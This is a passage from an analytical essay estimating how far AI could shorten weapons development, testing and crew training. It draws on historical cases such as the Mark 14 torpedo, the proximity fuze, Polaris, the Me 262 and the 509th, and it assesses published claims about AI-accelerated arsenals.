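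For a reliability of 90 percent this gives 21.9, so the tester needs 22 trials without a failure. For 99 percent it gives 229.1, so the tester needs 230.

| Reliability to show | Trials needed, all successful | Time at one trial a month |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 4 months |
| 80% | 11 | 11 months |
| 90% | 22 | 22 months |
| 95% | 45 | 3 years 9 months |
| 99% | 230 | 19 years 2 months |

Allowing one failure raises the number of trials needed to show 90 percent reliability from 22 to 38. To be likely to pass, the weapon must also be considerably more reliable than claimed. One that works exactly 90 percent of the time would get through 22 trials without a failure only about one time in ten. Even one that works 99 percent of the time would fail at least once in a fifth of such series.

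The formula does not include computing speed, so even if AI wrote the test plan in a minute and analyzed each result at once, the tester would still need 22 trials. Whether anyone runs them depends on the price. At the 1942 cost of $732 each, 22 proximity fuzes would have cost about $16,000. A flight test of a military missile can take years to plan and cost more than $100 million, so 22 could cost over $2 billion.

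The formula counts each trial only as a success or a failure, so AI could still speed up testing somewhat by using more detailed data. If sensors show that on each of three flights a fin carried a third of the load it can bear, that is much better evidence about the fin than three successes with no measurements. Testers can also run cheap trials on individual parts.

Each design change sets testing back, because earlier trials no longer count for whatever the change affects. If AI improved a missile every month and the test range could fire only one a month, no version would get more than one trial.

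Governments at war often accept weapons with less proof that they work. The Air Force used two GBU-28 bombs in combat and finished testing the weapon after the war. Because the Air Force had already postponed the test program, software could not have saved much time on it.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the US Navy's newest submarine torpedo in December 1941. The Navy's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, had run it on its range many times, according to ibiblio's *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the official history of the Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy's weapons office. But the runs were unrealistic. The Navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target before the war because torpedoes were expensive and scarce (Cox 2017, *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*).

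The torpedo had a secret exploder that could set off the warhead on impact or when it sensed the magnetic field beneath a ship. In 1926 an early version sank a submarine hulk on the first shot. The Navy made no other destructive test of the magnetic exploder before the war.

| Test | Date | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic exploder against a hulk | 8 May 1926 | 1 | Hulk sunk |
| Torpedoes fired through a fishing net, Australia | 20 June 1942 | 3 | Ran 8 to 15 feet too deep |
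| Torpedoes fired at an underwater cliff, Hawaii | late August 1943 | 3 | 1 dud |
| Dummy warheads dropped on a steel plate | soon afterwards | 10 | 7 duds |

The individual results of the later tests come from Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss*. The Naval Submarine League also counts ten drops, but two shots at the cliff rather than three.

Newport had missed the depth fault for years. Its practice torpedoes carried lighter heads than the real warhead. The depth recorder and the depth control were also both placed where the water pressure was misleading, so the records looked right. Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets as a check, but when the net results differed from the recorder's, it trusted the recorder. In 1938 a destroyer command off California saw practice torpedoes come up with mud on their heads from 90 feet down, but the Bureau's investigator blamed poor maintenance.

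By the time of the net test, submarines of the Pacific Fleet had fired over 800 torpedoes with very little success. The Bureau at first disputed the result but accepted it six weeks later, after its own trials. Once crews corrected for depth, more torpedoes exploded early, because they now entered a ship's magnetic field some distance from the hull. On 9 April 1943 the submarine Tunny fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese carriers from close range. The crew heard seven explosions, but all the torpedoes had exploded too early, and the carriers had only minor damage.

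In the summer of 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered the magnetic part of the torpedo exploder switched off. Cox and the Naval Submarine League date the order to 24 June, and ibiblio to 24 July. Crews then depended on direct hits, which revealed that the impact mechanism often failed too. That July the submarine Tinosa stopped a large tanker and fired nine more torpedoes at it from an ideal position, and all nine were duds. The drop tests showed that a square hit jammed the firing pin, while a glancing one set it off, so the crews who aimed best had the most duds. On 30 September 1943, almost 22 months after Pearl Harbor, the Barb sailed with the first 20 corrected torpedoes.

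These very small tests were enough because the faults were large. A fault that spoils 70 percent of shots has a 91 percent chance of appearing at least once in two trials. The Navy could probably have found the depth and dud faults before the war with fewer than 20 realistic trials. It could also have run the net and drop tests in the same month, since dropping a warhead onto a plate doesn't depend on depth control. Submarines at sea fired complete torpedoes, so their crews found the faults one after another.

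Modern simulation might have caught both faults without physical tests. The pressure along a torpedo's body and the force on a pin during a collision are routine calculations today, though someone would still have had to request them. Software that analyzed the combat reports would have done worse. A mid-1943 report listed only nine failures of the impact mechanism among more than 1,800 torpedoes fired by submarines from Pearl Harbor, but according to ibiblio's history, such reports were inaccurate. For example, an early explosion can look like a hit through a periscope.

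Navy submarines fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942 and sank 109 ships by the postwar count, according to Defense Media Network. The torpedo's faults, poor aim and cautious tactics all contributed to the low number of sinkings. The results from the net and the steel plate hold despite two objections. According to the Bureau's history, even the uncorrected Mark 14 gave better results than British and German torpedoes, and Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* argues that the usual account, which mostly blames the Bureau, needs substantial revision.

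The Bureau had improved versions of the magnetic exploder available by the fall of 1943, but most submariners in the Pacific still distrusted the device and refused to use them. After April 1944 nobody tried them in service.

### The proximity fuze

The fuze's developers began test-firing parts from guns almost immediately. In a farmyard in early 1941, they shot radio tubes straight up from a smoothbore gun made of gas pipe, then collected the remains to see what had broken. The Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes* describes the steps that followed.

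By September 1941, a complete fuze had survived a flight and worked at the end of it. In tests at the Dahlgren proving ground that month, many fuzes went off too early. In January 1942 slightly more than half worked, which the Navy considered good enough to bring in a manufacturer, Crosley. In April gunners fired at a full-size model airplane hanging from a balloon. In August the cruiser Cleveland fired at three radio-controlled drones and destroyed them all with four bursts on the first day, according to *APL and the VT Fuze*, from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that ran the program. Full production began in September.

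How much testing a weapon needs depends on how many copies its users will fire and how much they lose when one fails. A warship firing dozens of shells at an aircraft can tolerate a success rate of one half, but that rate would be far too low for a bomb that took a month to make.

In October 1942 Crosley was making 500 fuzes a day, and the Navy flew 10 percent of each day's batch to Dahlgren for test firing. Firing 50 fuzes measures the success rate to within about 12 percentage points, and a month of such firing narrows that to about two. A bad batch would show up within days, so the developers could fix problems at the factory while production continued. New fuzes eventually reached a success rate of 70 to 80 percent, but even testing on this scale did not get them to 90 percent.

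Some faults appeared only in service. The batteries ran down after several months in tropical heat, and waves could set off a fuze that flew low over the sea. Separate fixes were ready around May 1944, about 16 months after the first combat success, and a later model combined them. The battery fault took months to develop, so faster analysis of the early firings would not have revealed it. In a version for British guns, a safety device failed at the spin those guns gave the shell. The laboratory had tested it only at higher spins, a mismatch that a good test planner, human or AI, might have noticed.

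The safety rule, which was stricter than the rule for success, allowed no more than one shell in a million to burst at the muzzle. Proving this at 90 percent confidence by firing alone would have taken about 2.3 million shots without a burst, more than the 1.8 million fuzes used in all testing during the war. The laboratory instead tested the safety switches by the thousand, spinning samples as fast as a shell spins and then X-raying them. Tests like these suit automation because the parts are cheap and a machine can do the measuring.

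Allard credits part of the success to the breadth of the laboratory's responsibility, which ran from basic research through pilot production to testing and quality control. Newport also combined many of these jobs, so combining them can't be the whole explanation. The fuze laboratory sent its own scientists to the war zones with the fuzes, where they heard complaints directly. It also used early results to win over new users. Crews in the Mediterranean believed the instructors more readily because reports from the Pacific supported what the instructors said.

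### Polaris and Trinity

Missile developers can't fire fifty samples a day. The first Polaris test missile failed in September 1958, and several more failed before the first success in April 1959. A repair could create a new fault. According to FAS, after engineers changed the protective lining of the upper stage, the stage sometimes failed to stop when it should have and bumped into the vehicle carrying the warhead, so they had to change the lining again.

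According to Naval Gazing (2021), the Navy began testing the underwater launch separately from the flight in 1958, often with redwood logs in place of missiles. The George Washington fired two complete but unarmed missiles from under water on 20 July 1960, and both reached their targets. The submarine left on its first patrol with 16 missiles on 15 November, almost four months later.

Two successes in a row show only that reliability is at least 32 percent, at 90 percent confidence. The Navy also had results from the development flights, and it was in a hurry. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program* describes the work after Sputnik as a three-year crash effort, which supports the shorter estimate of how long Polaris ran at crash pace.

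The submarine had been in commission since 30 December 1959, so the missile was probably what delayed the patrol in the first half of 1960. If AI had helped the engineers avoid the whole run of failures, the patrol might have come up to six months earlier, after 54 months instead of 60, a speedup of 1.11. The real gain would probably have been smaller, because a new submarine needs months of trials of its own.

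The atomic bomb program tested even less. On 7 May 1945 the scientists in New Mexico exploded about 100 tons of TNT to check their instruments. On 16 July, in the Trinity test, they exploded the plutonium device, which was as powerful as about 20,000 tons of TNT, more than most of them had guessed. Three weeks later the Army dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without a full test, and then a second plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

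One successful test demonstrates a reliability of only 10 percent at 90 percent confidence by the formula. The scientists trusted the bombs far more than that because they had tested the parts separately and had a theory that explained how the whole bomb worked. They trusted the uranium bomb most, since it used familiar gun techniques. Testing it would also have used up all the uranium on hand, and enough for another bomb was not due until mid-September. They had more doubts about the plutonium bomb, and the next load of plutonium was only weeks away, so a test made sense.

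### How far simulation can replace tests

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992 and then stopped. Its laboratories now keep the weapons in service with supercomputer simulations, inspections of old warheads, and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. This is the best example of calculation replacing a whole class of tests, but the calculations still depend on the old tests. Scientists check each simulation code against past explosions, then use it for weapons much like those tested. The W93, a new warhead for the Navy's submarine missiles, will use a nuclear design based on parts that the laboratories tested before 1992.

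A weapon based on a new principle would have no such record. Livermore's first two test devices tried something new, and both failed. If a simulation's code left out something that matters in the real weapon, AI could run it a million times and get the same wrong answer each time.

A few real trials protect well against the worst mistakes. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a simulation misses a fault that would ruin half of all flights. After four successful flights, the chance of such a fault is below 1 percent. But if the missed fault would ruin only one flight in 20, the chance is still about 8 percent after four successes and about 4 percent after 20. A program with good simulation could therefore skip many development flights and still know little about how often its weapon would fail in service.

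Engineers can trust a simulation more when they can check each part of the physics separately, as they can for the collision that jammed the Mark 14's firing pin. High-speed flight through the atmosphere is harder to simulate because heat, air flow and vibration affect one another.

### Test capacity today and the Atrax flight

Ground equipment can't fully test hypersonic weapons, which maneuver while flying at more than five times the speed of sound. Many of the wind tunnels that reproduce the heat of such flight run for only a fraction of a second. Sandia, the laboratory that designs the nonnuclear parts of American warheads, instead launches instruments on sounding rockets, which are small rockets that carry experiments without going into orbit. One of its newer vehicles imitated the path of a gliding weapon for over a minute, according to Sandia Lab News.

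Full weapon tests are scarcer. They have to fit into the armed services' crowded schedule, and a program can lose its slot because of a single problem on the ground. In 2023 the Army called off two planned launches of its Dark Eagle hypersonic missile after problems before liftoff, and the next successful flight came in June 2024.

The Pentagon is paying for more hypersonic testing capacity. In January 2025 it gave the defense company Kratos a contract worth up to $1.45 billion for cheaper and more frequent test flights. Stratolaunch announced in May 2025 that it had flown and recovered an uncrewed hypersonic aircraft twice. Engineers can examine a recovered aircraft for damage and use it for the next experiment.

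Sandia's Atrax rocket flight shows how long one good measurement can take. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system*, the flight measured the vibration that a warhead undergoes as it reenters the atmosphere, which is difficult to reproduce on the ground. ExchangeMonitor's *Sandia sounding rocket test provides data for W93 warhead development* reported on 1 September 2026 that the rocket flew from Hawaii about 18 months after Sandia received the funding and about two years before the W93's first scheduled flight test.

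The team moved quickly partly because the vehicle did not have to look like the finished weapon. It carried sensors for the pressure and heat outside as well as the vibration inside, while ordinary tests measure only the vibration. Engineers can now compare each computer model, whether of heat, air flow or structure, with the flight data and see which is wrong, which a pass-or-fail result would not have allowed.

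| Sandia rocket flights | Development time | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | 16 months | First flight of the program |
| April 2019 | under 11 months | Two different payloads on consecutive days |
| Atrax, reported September 2026 | about 18 months | New reentry vehicle, separation system and three-stage rocket |

The times for 2018 and 2019 come from ASDNews' *Sandia Launches a Bus Into Space* (2019). They suggest that simple repeat flights take under a year and ambitious ones a year and a half, with very capable computers available throughout. They don't show a trend, since Atrax had far more new hardware. At the start of the program, Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia delivers first DOE sounding rocket program since 1990s* expressed the hope, based on one launch, that frequent rocket flights could help cut weapons research and development from as many as 15 years to under five.

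Companies report faster work on simpler missiles. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Liquid Rocket Engine Flight Test Shows Promise for Affordable Hypersonic Missiles*, the head of the engine maker Ursa Major says his company took eight months to go from contract to a flight-ready missile. If that is right, even a new vehicle can make its first flight within a year. But one flight is far short of the 22 that would show 90 percent reliability, as are Aires Tide's two balloon drops.

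### What AI could take out of a test program

AI can help most before testing begins, by choosing the tests. Suppose ten conditions might affect a missile, such as temperature, angle and age, and each has two settings. There are 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen trials can cover every combination of settings for any two conditions. Statisticians have known how to construct such plans for decades, so AI's contribution would be to suggest which ten conditions matter, by reading old failure reports from similar weapons. For the Mark 14 torpedo, a list that included warhead weight and angle of impact would have been very useful.

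AI already speeds up the analysis of test results. Chen reports in *AI on its way to replacing humans in hypersonic weapon design* that Chinese software finds shock waves in wind tunnel images without having been told what to look for. Its developers say that tests at Mach 8 and above produce much more data, so the software would ease the load on tunnel staff. Faster analysis matters most when a program needs the results before it can build the next version.

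A hypothetical missile program shows how the savings might add up. It has six rounds of development flights, and each round takes two months of analysis and redesign plus three months of building hardware and waiting for the test range. The program then fires 22 missiles of the final design, at two a month, to prove reliability.

| Case | Development flights | Proof firings | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
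| Without AI | 6 rounds, 30 months | 11 months | 41 months | |
| Analysis and redesign take no time | 6 rounds, 18 months | 11 months | 29 months | 1.41 |
| The same, with two fewer rounds | 4 rounds, 12 months | 11 months | 23 months | 1.78 |

The last row assumes that simulation and better instruments catch a third of the faults before range testing, which is plausible for a missile similar to earlier ones but optimistic for a new kind. Much of this calculation does not apply to cheap drones, which get thousands of trials in combat. For an expensive missile, the proof firings now take almost half of the 23 months, and they would go faster only if the government bought more missiles to fire and made more range time available.

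## Trained operators, maintenance and tactics

A missile that has passed its proof firings is still no use to an army that can't operate and maintain it. Besides trained people, the army needs manuals, spare parts and tactics, including a plan for which other forces will support the missile. Some of this work has to be redone for each new version. A software update that doesn't change the controls may take the crew an afternoon to learn, while a new engine requires new spare parts and another course for the mechanics.

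### Flying hours in Germany and America

According to *Strategy for Defeat*, Murray's (1983) history of the German air force, new German pilots had at least as many flying hours as new British pilots until the late summer of 1942. In the second half of 1943, they had barely half as many as their enemies. In the types of aircraft they would fly in combat, they had a third as many hours as British pilots and a fifth as many as American pilots.

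By the next summer the gap was wider still. These figures for July 1944 come from Weapons and Warfare, a hobby history site.

| New pilots | Total flying hours | Hours in the combat type |
|---|---|---|
| German | about 120 | 15 to 20 |
| British | about 350 | 100 |
| American | 400 | nearly 200 |

The site is a weak source, but the German total is close to the 107 to 112 hours in Lone Sentry's copy of a wartime US Army manual, *TM-E 30-451 Handbook on German Military Forces*. The manual puts the whole course for a single-engine fighter pilot at seven to eight months.

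Murray describes a vicious circle in which heavy losses forced the German flight schools to shorten their courses, the less skilled pilots died sooner, and the schools then had to hurry even more. In the first half of 1943, the fighter force lost as many aircraft to accidents and other noncombat causes as to the enemy. German factories raised average fighter output from 311 a month in 1941 to 434 in 1942, yet the air force had only 1,561 fighters in January 1944, compared with 1,369 in May 1940. Faster production did little to strengthen the air force because it was losing aircraft and pilots so quickly.

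The Me 262 jet, much faster than any Allied fighter, arrived in the middle of this. According to Bradsher (2014), in *The German Jet Me-262 in 1944*, German factories built about 277 of them as fighters in the last three months of 1944, but probably only 40 saw combat. Some of those finished in December may not have reached a unit in time. He attributes the rest of the gap to poor maintenance and too little pilot training. Fuel was so short that one commander could hardly give his pilots the minimum number of flying hours. Brake trouble sent some jets off the runway, and others were waiting for replacement engines.

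In October 1944 Major Walter Nowotny took a unit of 30 jets to airfields near Osnabrück. He thought his pilots needed much more training, but his superiors demanded operations at once. The unit flew three or four sorties a day and shot down between 22 and 50 aircraft in a month. By then it had three serviceable jets left, having lost most of the others to technical faults and pilot errors.

According to Osprey Publishing, the conversion course for the Me 262 jet began with three days of theory, then five hours in ordinary twin-engine aircraft, another day of theory, and half a day of starting the engines and taxiing. Students could then fly with an instructor if a two-seat version was free. Almost 29,000 people were building Me 262s at the end of 1944, but a month later the training unit had only three two-seaters.

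A modern simulator would have helped these pilots a great deal, because they could have trained without using aviation fuel or risking their lives. One Me 262 pilot, quoted by Weapons and Warfare, recalled comrades with only about a hundred flying hours in total who could take off and land but were of little use in combat. Simulated fights might have partly fixed that, but not the brake problems or the missing engines. An earlier or better design would have gained Germany little in late 1944, when it already had more jets than it could fly.

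The Americans took some pilots out of combat to train others. *They Too Served* (Kelley, 2001) describes a group at Goxhill, England, with a planned strength of nearly 700 staff, that gave more than 2,400 fighter pilots extra training before they joined combat units. One general recommended that at least half of the aircrew instructors have recent combat experience, even though this would temporarily take them away from the fighting. An AI tutor trained on combat reports and flight records might have let more of those veterans stay at the front. Germany would have gained more from such a tutor because it could not spare its veterans.

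### The crews of the 509th

The crews who dropped the atomic bombs began training almost a year before a bomb was ready. In September 1944, the Army Air Forces moved an existing squadron, the 393rd, from Nebraska to Wendover Field, Utah, according to History of War's *509th Composite Group (USAAF)*. The squadron was already learning to fly the B-29 bomber. On 17 December it became the core of a new unit, the 509th Composite Group, which immediately began training in fifteen modified B-29s, according to Hill Air Force Base's *509th Composite Group* (2007). The Hiroshima mission took place less than eight months later, about eleven months after the move to Utah.

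Los Alamos also needed aircraft, for test drops of the bomb it was still developing. It had set out this need by August 1944, particularly for the plutonium design, according to the Nuclear Museum. Twenty modified B-29s came to Wendover, fifteen for the crews and five for the laboratory's drop tests, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The crews practiced with dummy bombs of the same unusual shape and weight as the real ones, and the drops helped engineers correct the aircraft's weight distribution, the Atomic Heritage Foundation reports. Some of the group then spent a month in Cuba, flying long distances over water without other aircraft, as described by Voices of the Manhattan Project.

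None of this delayed the first bombing, which had to wait until mid-July 1945 for uranium. If the crews had waited for a finished weapon before training for eleven months, the first use would have come in the summer of 1946, about 46 months after the go-ahead instead of 35. Training could overlap with development because the bomber already existed, engineers knew the bomb's rough shape and weight long before they had the material for it, and only one squadron was needed.

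AI tutors could have halved the crews' training time without making the bombing happen any sooner. They would matter more for a weapon that needs thousands of operators, or one whose users can't practice until the first copies leave the factory, as with the Me 262.

### Biddle's argument

*Military Power* (2004), by the American political scientist Stephen Biddle, makes the best-known general argument for the importance of skill. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), Biddle sorted existing explanations of victory into three kinds: greater numbers, better technology, and force employment, meaning the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses what it has. He thought the third had been neglected. Kugler's (2005) review of the book says Biddle gave force employment as big a role as the size of the forces and the sophistication of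 their technology.

He claims that technology has opposite effects depending on how forces fight, according to a summary by his publisher, Princeton University Press. Firepower has grown enormously since 1900. Troops who move in the open in large groups suffer more from each improvement, while troops who spread out, use cover and suppress enemy fire suffer much less. A new gun may therefore do great damage to a badly trained army and less than expected to a well-trained one. If that is right, an army can't judge a new weapon by its test results alone, and a side that has had a year to learn its old weapon may beat a side that received a better one last month.

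Horowitz and Rosen (2005), in *Evolution or Revolution?*, called the book a major contribution. But a serious objection to the theory is that how well an army fights is hard to measure apart from whether it won. Well-trained armies also tend to be richer, better supplied and better equipped, so it is hard to say how much of a victory came from skill. The German pilots of 1944, for example, had a third of the Americans' flying hours, but they were also outnumbered and short of fuel, and their inexperience was partly a result of losing.

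Biddle's theory is also about land battles, and it fits some weapons badly. The 509th's crews were very good, but it was the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, and no change in Japanese infantry tactics would have prevented that. Nowotny's handful of undertrained jet pilots still shot down at least 22 aircraft. A large enough advance in technology can make up for a lot of poor training. Biddle's argument is most convincing for weapons that offer a much smaller advance than the first jet or the first atomic bomb, as most new versions of a weapon do.

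### Training a Patriot crew and a drone pilot

The Patriot air defense system needs three kinds of specialist to operate it, according to the U.S. Army's *MOS 14E* (2019), and others to repair it. The table gives the job training for two of the operator specialties and for the repairers. Every recruit first does ten weeks of basic training.

| Role | Job course | With basic training |
|---|---|---|
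| Launcher operator | 10 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Fire-control operator | 20 weeks | 30 weeks |
| System repairer | 33 weeks | 43 weeks |

The fire-control figure is from the U.S. Army's *AIT Advanced Individual Training*. The launcher and repair figures are older. The launcher figure comes from Brabenec (2012), *3-6th ADA Soldiers conquer capstone*, and the repair figure from an archived U.S. Army page from about 2013. All three courses train individuals, who still have to practice as a crew afterwards.

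Experienced people learn much faster. In early 2023, 65 Ukrainian soldiers completed an accelerated Patriot course at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, in about ten weeks, learning operation and maintenance at the same time. NTSA's *Missile Defense* notes that they were not beginners, and the Ukrainian army had hand-picked them. They also had about 20 instructors and nearly as many interpreters, or roughly three staff for every five students. AI could now do much of the interpreting and some of the teaching, which would let an army run more such courses at once. It would not give recruits the year of combat experience these students already had.

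Learning to operate small drones takes far less time. The US Army's Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course, which began at Fort Rucker, Alabama, in August 2025, lasted about three weeks and included simulator training. Graduates continue learning in their units, and would need to keep doing so in a war where jamming and tactics changed every few weeks.

### Weapons that need no operator

Software can fly a drone or aim a missile without a training course, but replacing every operator with it would not make a new Patriot unit ready any sooner. By the figures above, a unit starting from recruits would have its fire-control operators after 30 weeks but its repairers only after 43. If AI tutors instead halved every job course, the repairers would be ready after 26.5 weeks, a speedup of 1.62. An army in a hurry could also retrain repairers from other systems, so the gain in practice would probably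 be smaller.

Better instruction may therefore save more time than autonomy on a complicated system. The reverse is true for small drones, because broken ones are usually thrown away and most of the training is in piloting. Someone still has to bring the drones forward, charge them, load the mission and launch them, but one person can do this for many drones.

The Pentagon already uses AI for some training. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, reported to Congress in May 2026 that its staff had over 60,000 AI agents, some of which were replacing printed manuals. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) also describes Ender's Foundry, a simulation project that uses data from live exercises to develop new tactics and improve how people and machines work together. He gave no figures on how much time either had saved. The Pentagon's AI platform had 1.2 million users,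 about one in forty of whom had received training.

In a crash program, AI could draft manuals from the design files and revise them with each design change, so that mechanics would not have to wait for them. A simulator built from the same files could let crews practice before the first weapon arrived, but it would also teach them any wrong expectations the designers had about the weapon. The Mark 14 torpedo, for example, ran deeper than its designers expected, so a simulator built from its design files would have taught crews to trust its depth settings.

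### Rules, trust and other forces

Leaders can take a long time to decide what a weapon is for. Hitler wanted the Me 262 as a bomber, and in September 1944 German factories built 72 of the bomber version and only 19 of the fighter. Bradsher estimates that this delayed its use as a fighter by six months. A reader commenting on his article put the delay at less than a month and blamed the engine. AI could have set out the case for the fighter in an hour, but the commanders had already heard it from their own pilots. In November Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, forbade his officers to discuss the question further.

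The Pentagon's January 2023 directive required senior officials to review many autonomous weapon designs before development and again before fielding, with a waiver for urgent military need. A crash program would presumably get the waiver. Even so, Stanley describes the Pentagon's drone swarm project, Swarm Forge, as only semi-autonomous.

Commanders also need reasons to trust a weapon. If an autonomous weapon behaves badly, its users could still distrust it after engineers fix it, as happened with the magnetic torpedo exploder.

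New weapons also depend on older ones. Nowotny's jets were so vulnerable during takeoff and landing that a whole group of propeller fighters and heavy anti-aircraft fire had to protect them. Software has the same problem. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Stanley wrote that the idea was right but not enough, because good image-recognition models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow" in which analysts turned between eight separate screens. Engineers had to work beside the users and rebuild the process around them, and he describes the result as the product of seven years.

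Once that work was done, use spread quickly. The number of users quadrupled during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, and Stanley says coordinating strikes in the region went from taking weeks to taking hours. He runs the office responsible and cites no outside check. If the figures are correct, they suggest that a force can adopt new software in weeks when it fits a system people already use.

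### The cost of changing versions too often

Each new version of a weapon takes crews away from their work for retraining. If a new version arrives every T weeks and retraining takes r weeks, a crew is ready for only T − r weeks out of every T. To match a crew that kept the old weapon, it must achieve T / (T − r) times as much in each week it is ready.

| New version every | Retraining time | Share of time lost | Improvement needed to break even |
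|---|---|---|---|
| 52 weeks | 3 weeks | 6% | 6% |
| 26 weeks | 3 weeks | 12% | 13% |
| 9 weeks | 3 weeks | 33% | 50% |
| 52 weeks | 10 weeks | 19% | 24% |
| 26 weeks | 10 weeks | 38% | 63% |
| 9 weeks | 10 weeks | 100% | never ready |

The first jets might have passed even the harder tests in this table, but a missile with 10 percent more range would fail most of them. AI tutors would reduce r, and designers could reduce it more by keeping the controls the same from one version to the next. Users of a drone that flies itself might need almost no retraining, so it is best suited to very frequent new versions.

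Keeping several versions of a weapon in service requires more spare parts as well as retraining. Suppose a force expects 16 random failures of some part in a month and wants a 95 percent chance of having enough spares. With one version in service, it needs 23. With four versions in equal numbers, whose parts aren't interchangeable, it needs eight of each, or 32, to have at least that chance for each version. It also needs four sets of manuals and mechanics who know all four versions. 3D printing could reduce the stock of simple parts, but probably not of engines or electronics.

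A force can also skip versions. If a laboratory finishes a new version every nine weeks and each one requires three weeks of retraining, a unit that adopts every third version spends 11 percent of its time retraining instead of 33 percent. However, its weapon is on average one version out of date.

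## Testing the claim that weapon generations could take months

Since 2024, several people have claimed that AI will produce new weapons far faster than any crash program has. The five best-known claims differ on what counts as finishing a weapon, and some don't define it at all.

### Five claims

The boldest promise comes from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. In a memo of 9 January, its secretary, Pete Hegseth, launched seven AI projects. One of them, Open Arsenal, aims at "turning intel into weapons in hours not years", starting from technical intelligence, which is what analysts learn by studying an enemy's equipment. Hegseth did not define a weapon or say when one would count as finished. All seven projects had to give a first demonstration within six months, but a demonstration can be a design on a screen.

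Most of his concrete orders concern administration. He told officials to handle approvals, certification, contracts and hiring as if the country were at war, and he created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive rules Congress has not written into law. The board meets monthly, so a project could wait weeks for a waiver. These orders would bring a peacetime program closer to the pace of a crash program, but they would do little to speed up a program already running at that pace.

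American engineers quickly turned intelligence into a weapon during World War II. They received salvaged parts of the V-1, the German flying bomb, in July 1944 and flew their copy, the JB-2, that October. Industry had built more than a thousand by the time Japan surrendered, 13 months after the parts arrived, but no unit had fired one in combat. Because the engineers were copying an existing weapon, this was about the easiest case of the rapid development that Open Arsenal predicts.

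In War on the Rocks, Brandon Williams, who runs the US nuclear weapons agency, argues that "the means to quickly field bespoke nuclear weapons" would discourage rivals from introducing new nuclear weapons. A weapon is fielded when forces have it, so his endpoint is clearer than Hegseth's. But he doesn't say how many months fielding should take, only that he wants it to be quick enough to influence an adversary's decisions, and he concedes that warhead development takes years.

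The claim about China is a headline, "AI is massively increasing China's new weapon development speed", which Observatorio Global UDLAP repeats from the *South China Morning Post* of 27 May 2026. It gives no figure and doesn't specify an endpoint for development, and the study behind it concerns ChatBearing, a system for designing bearings. Other evidence on China is limited. Desmarais (2026) reports for Euronews that experts can't tell how far the country has got with military AI. Three Georgetown University researchers reviewed thousands of Chinese military procurement requests, and according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, many set short deadlines so that the army can test cheaply and quickly. The requests don't show whether the army received what it wanted.

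Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most detailed military claim in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any person, and in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* he predicts "the military technological advances of a century compressed to less than a decade". He argues that a lead of one to three years would be decisive, and that a lead of "mere months" might be if AI improves very fast. In the chapter *The Project*, he says the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. His claim has the latest endpoint of the five, since a decisive advantage requires weapons that work in a war. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essay's dated forecasts and found those on computing and energy more convincing than those on politics, but the military forecasts are not due yet.

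In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the broadest claim. They write in the abstract that AI could drive "a century of technological progress over just a few years", while in the body of the paper they argue that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They mean progress across all technology, so they don't define an endpoint for weapons development.

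Taken literally, even this claim would not mean a new generation of fighter every few months. The F-15 entered American service in 1976 and its successor, the F-22, in December 2005, almost 30 years later. At ten times the usual speed, that gap would be about three years. If a century of progress took four years, 25 times the usual speed, the gap would be about 14 months. The average program in GAO's list would take 13 months instead of 132 at the lower speed, and about five at the higher.

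MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine the past century running ten times faster. In their version, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. In reality, the first load of uranium spent about as long in the Hanford reactor as the entire imagined project takes. They present this as a thought experiment and say that a real acceleration would be uneven.

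### Epoch AI's method

In July 2026 Epoch AI proposed a way to make such claims testable. A forecaster would choose one technology, define it concretely, and specify what the AI can do (for example, replace any remote worker), how much computing each copy needs and what machines it controls. The forecaster would then estimate how long that AI would take or what resources it would use. Epoch AI's researchers prefer this to forecasting economic growth, because a growth rate doesn't show when any particular technology will arrive. They know of only one public example, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy full of robots and found that it could double in size within weeks.

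The estimates below measure the time from approval of a crash program until useful numbers of the weapon are in service with trained units, in a country with industry comparable to that of the United States or China. They assume AI that matches the best human experts at anything a person can do on a computer, works much faster than people, is available in unlimited numbers, and already runs on classified networks. This is more than the AI of 2026 can do. The estimates also assume that workers, machine tools, test ranges and robots stay as they are now, although AI can plan the work and advise the workers.

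The last two columns are original estimates that rest on the reasoning under each heading. No source gives them.

| Weapon class | What binds | Precedent | New version (own estimate) | New generation (own estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tools | Access to the target, and testing on a copy of it | WannaCry, 4 weeks | Hours to weeks | Weeks to 1 year |
| Small drones | Combat trials and scarce parts | Ukrainian interceptors, about 6 months | 2 to 8 weeks | 4 to 12 months |
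| Cruise missiles | Flight tests and engines | V-1, 24 months | 3 to 9 months | 15 to 36 months |
| Combat aircraft | Engines and flight tests | P-80, 25 months to 83 aircraft | Weeks for software, 6 to 18 months for hardware | 2 to 8 years |
| Nuclear warheads | Plants for nuclear parts, and proof | Atomic bomb, 35 months; B61-13, 19 months | 1 to 2 years | 3 to 10 years |

### Cyber tools

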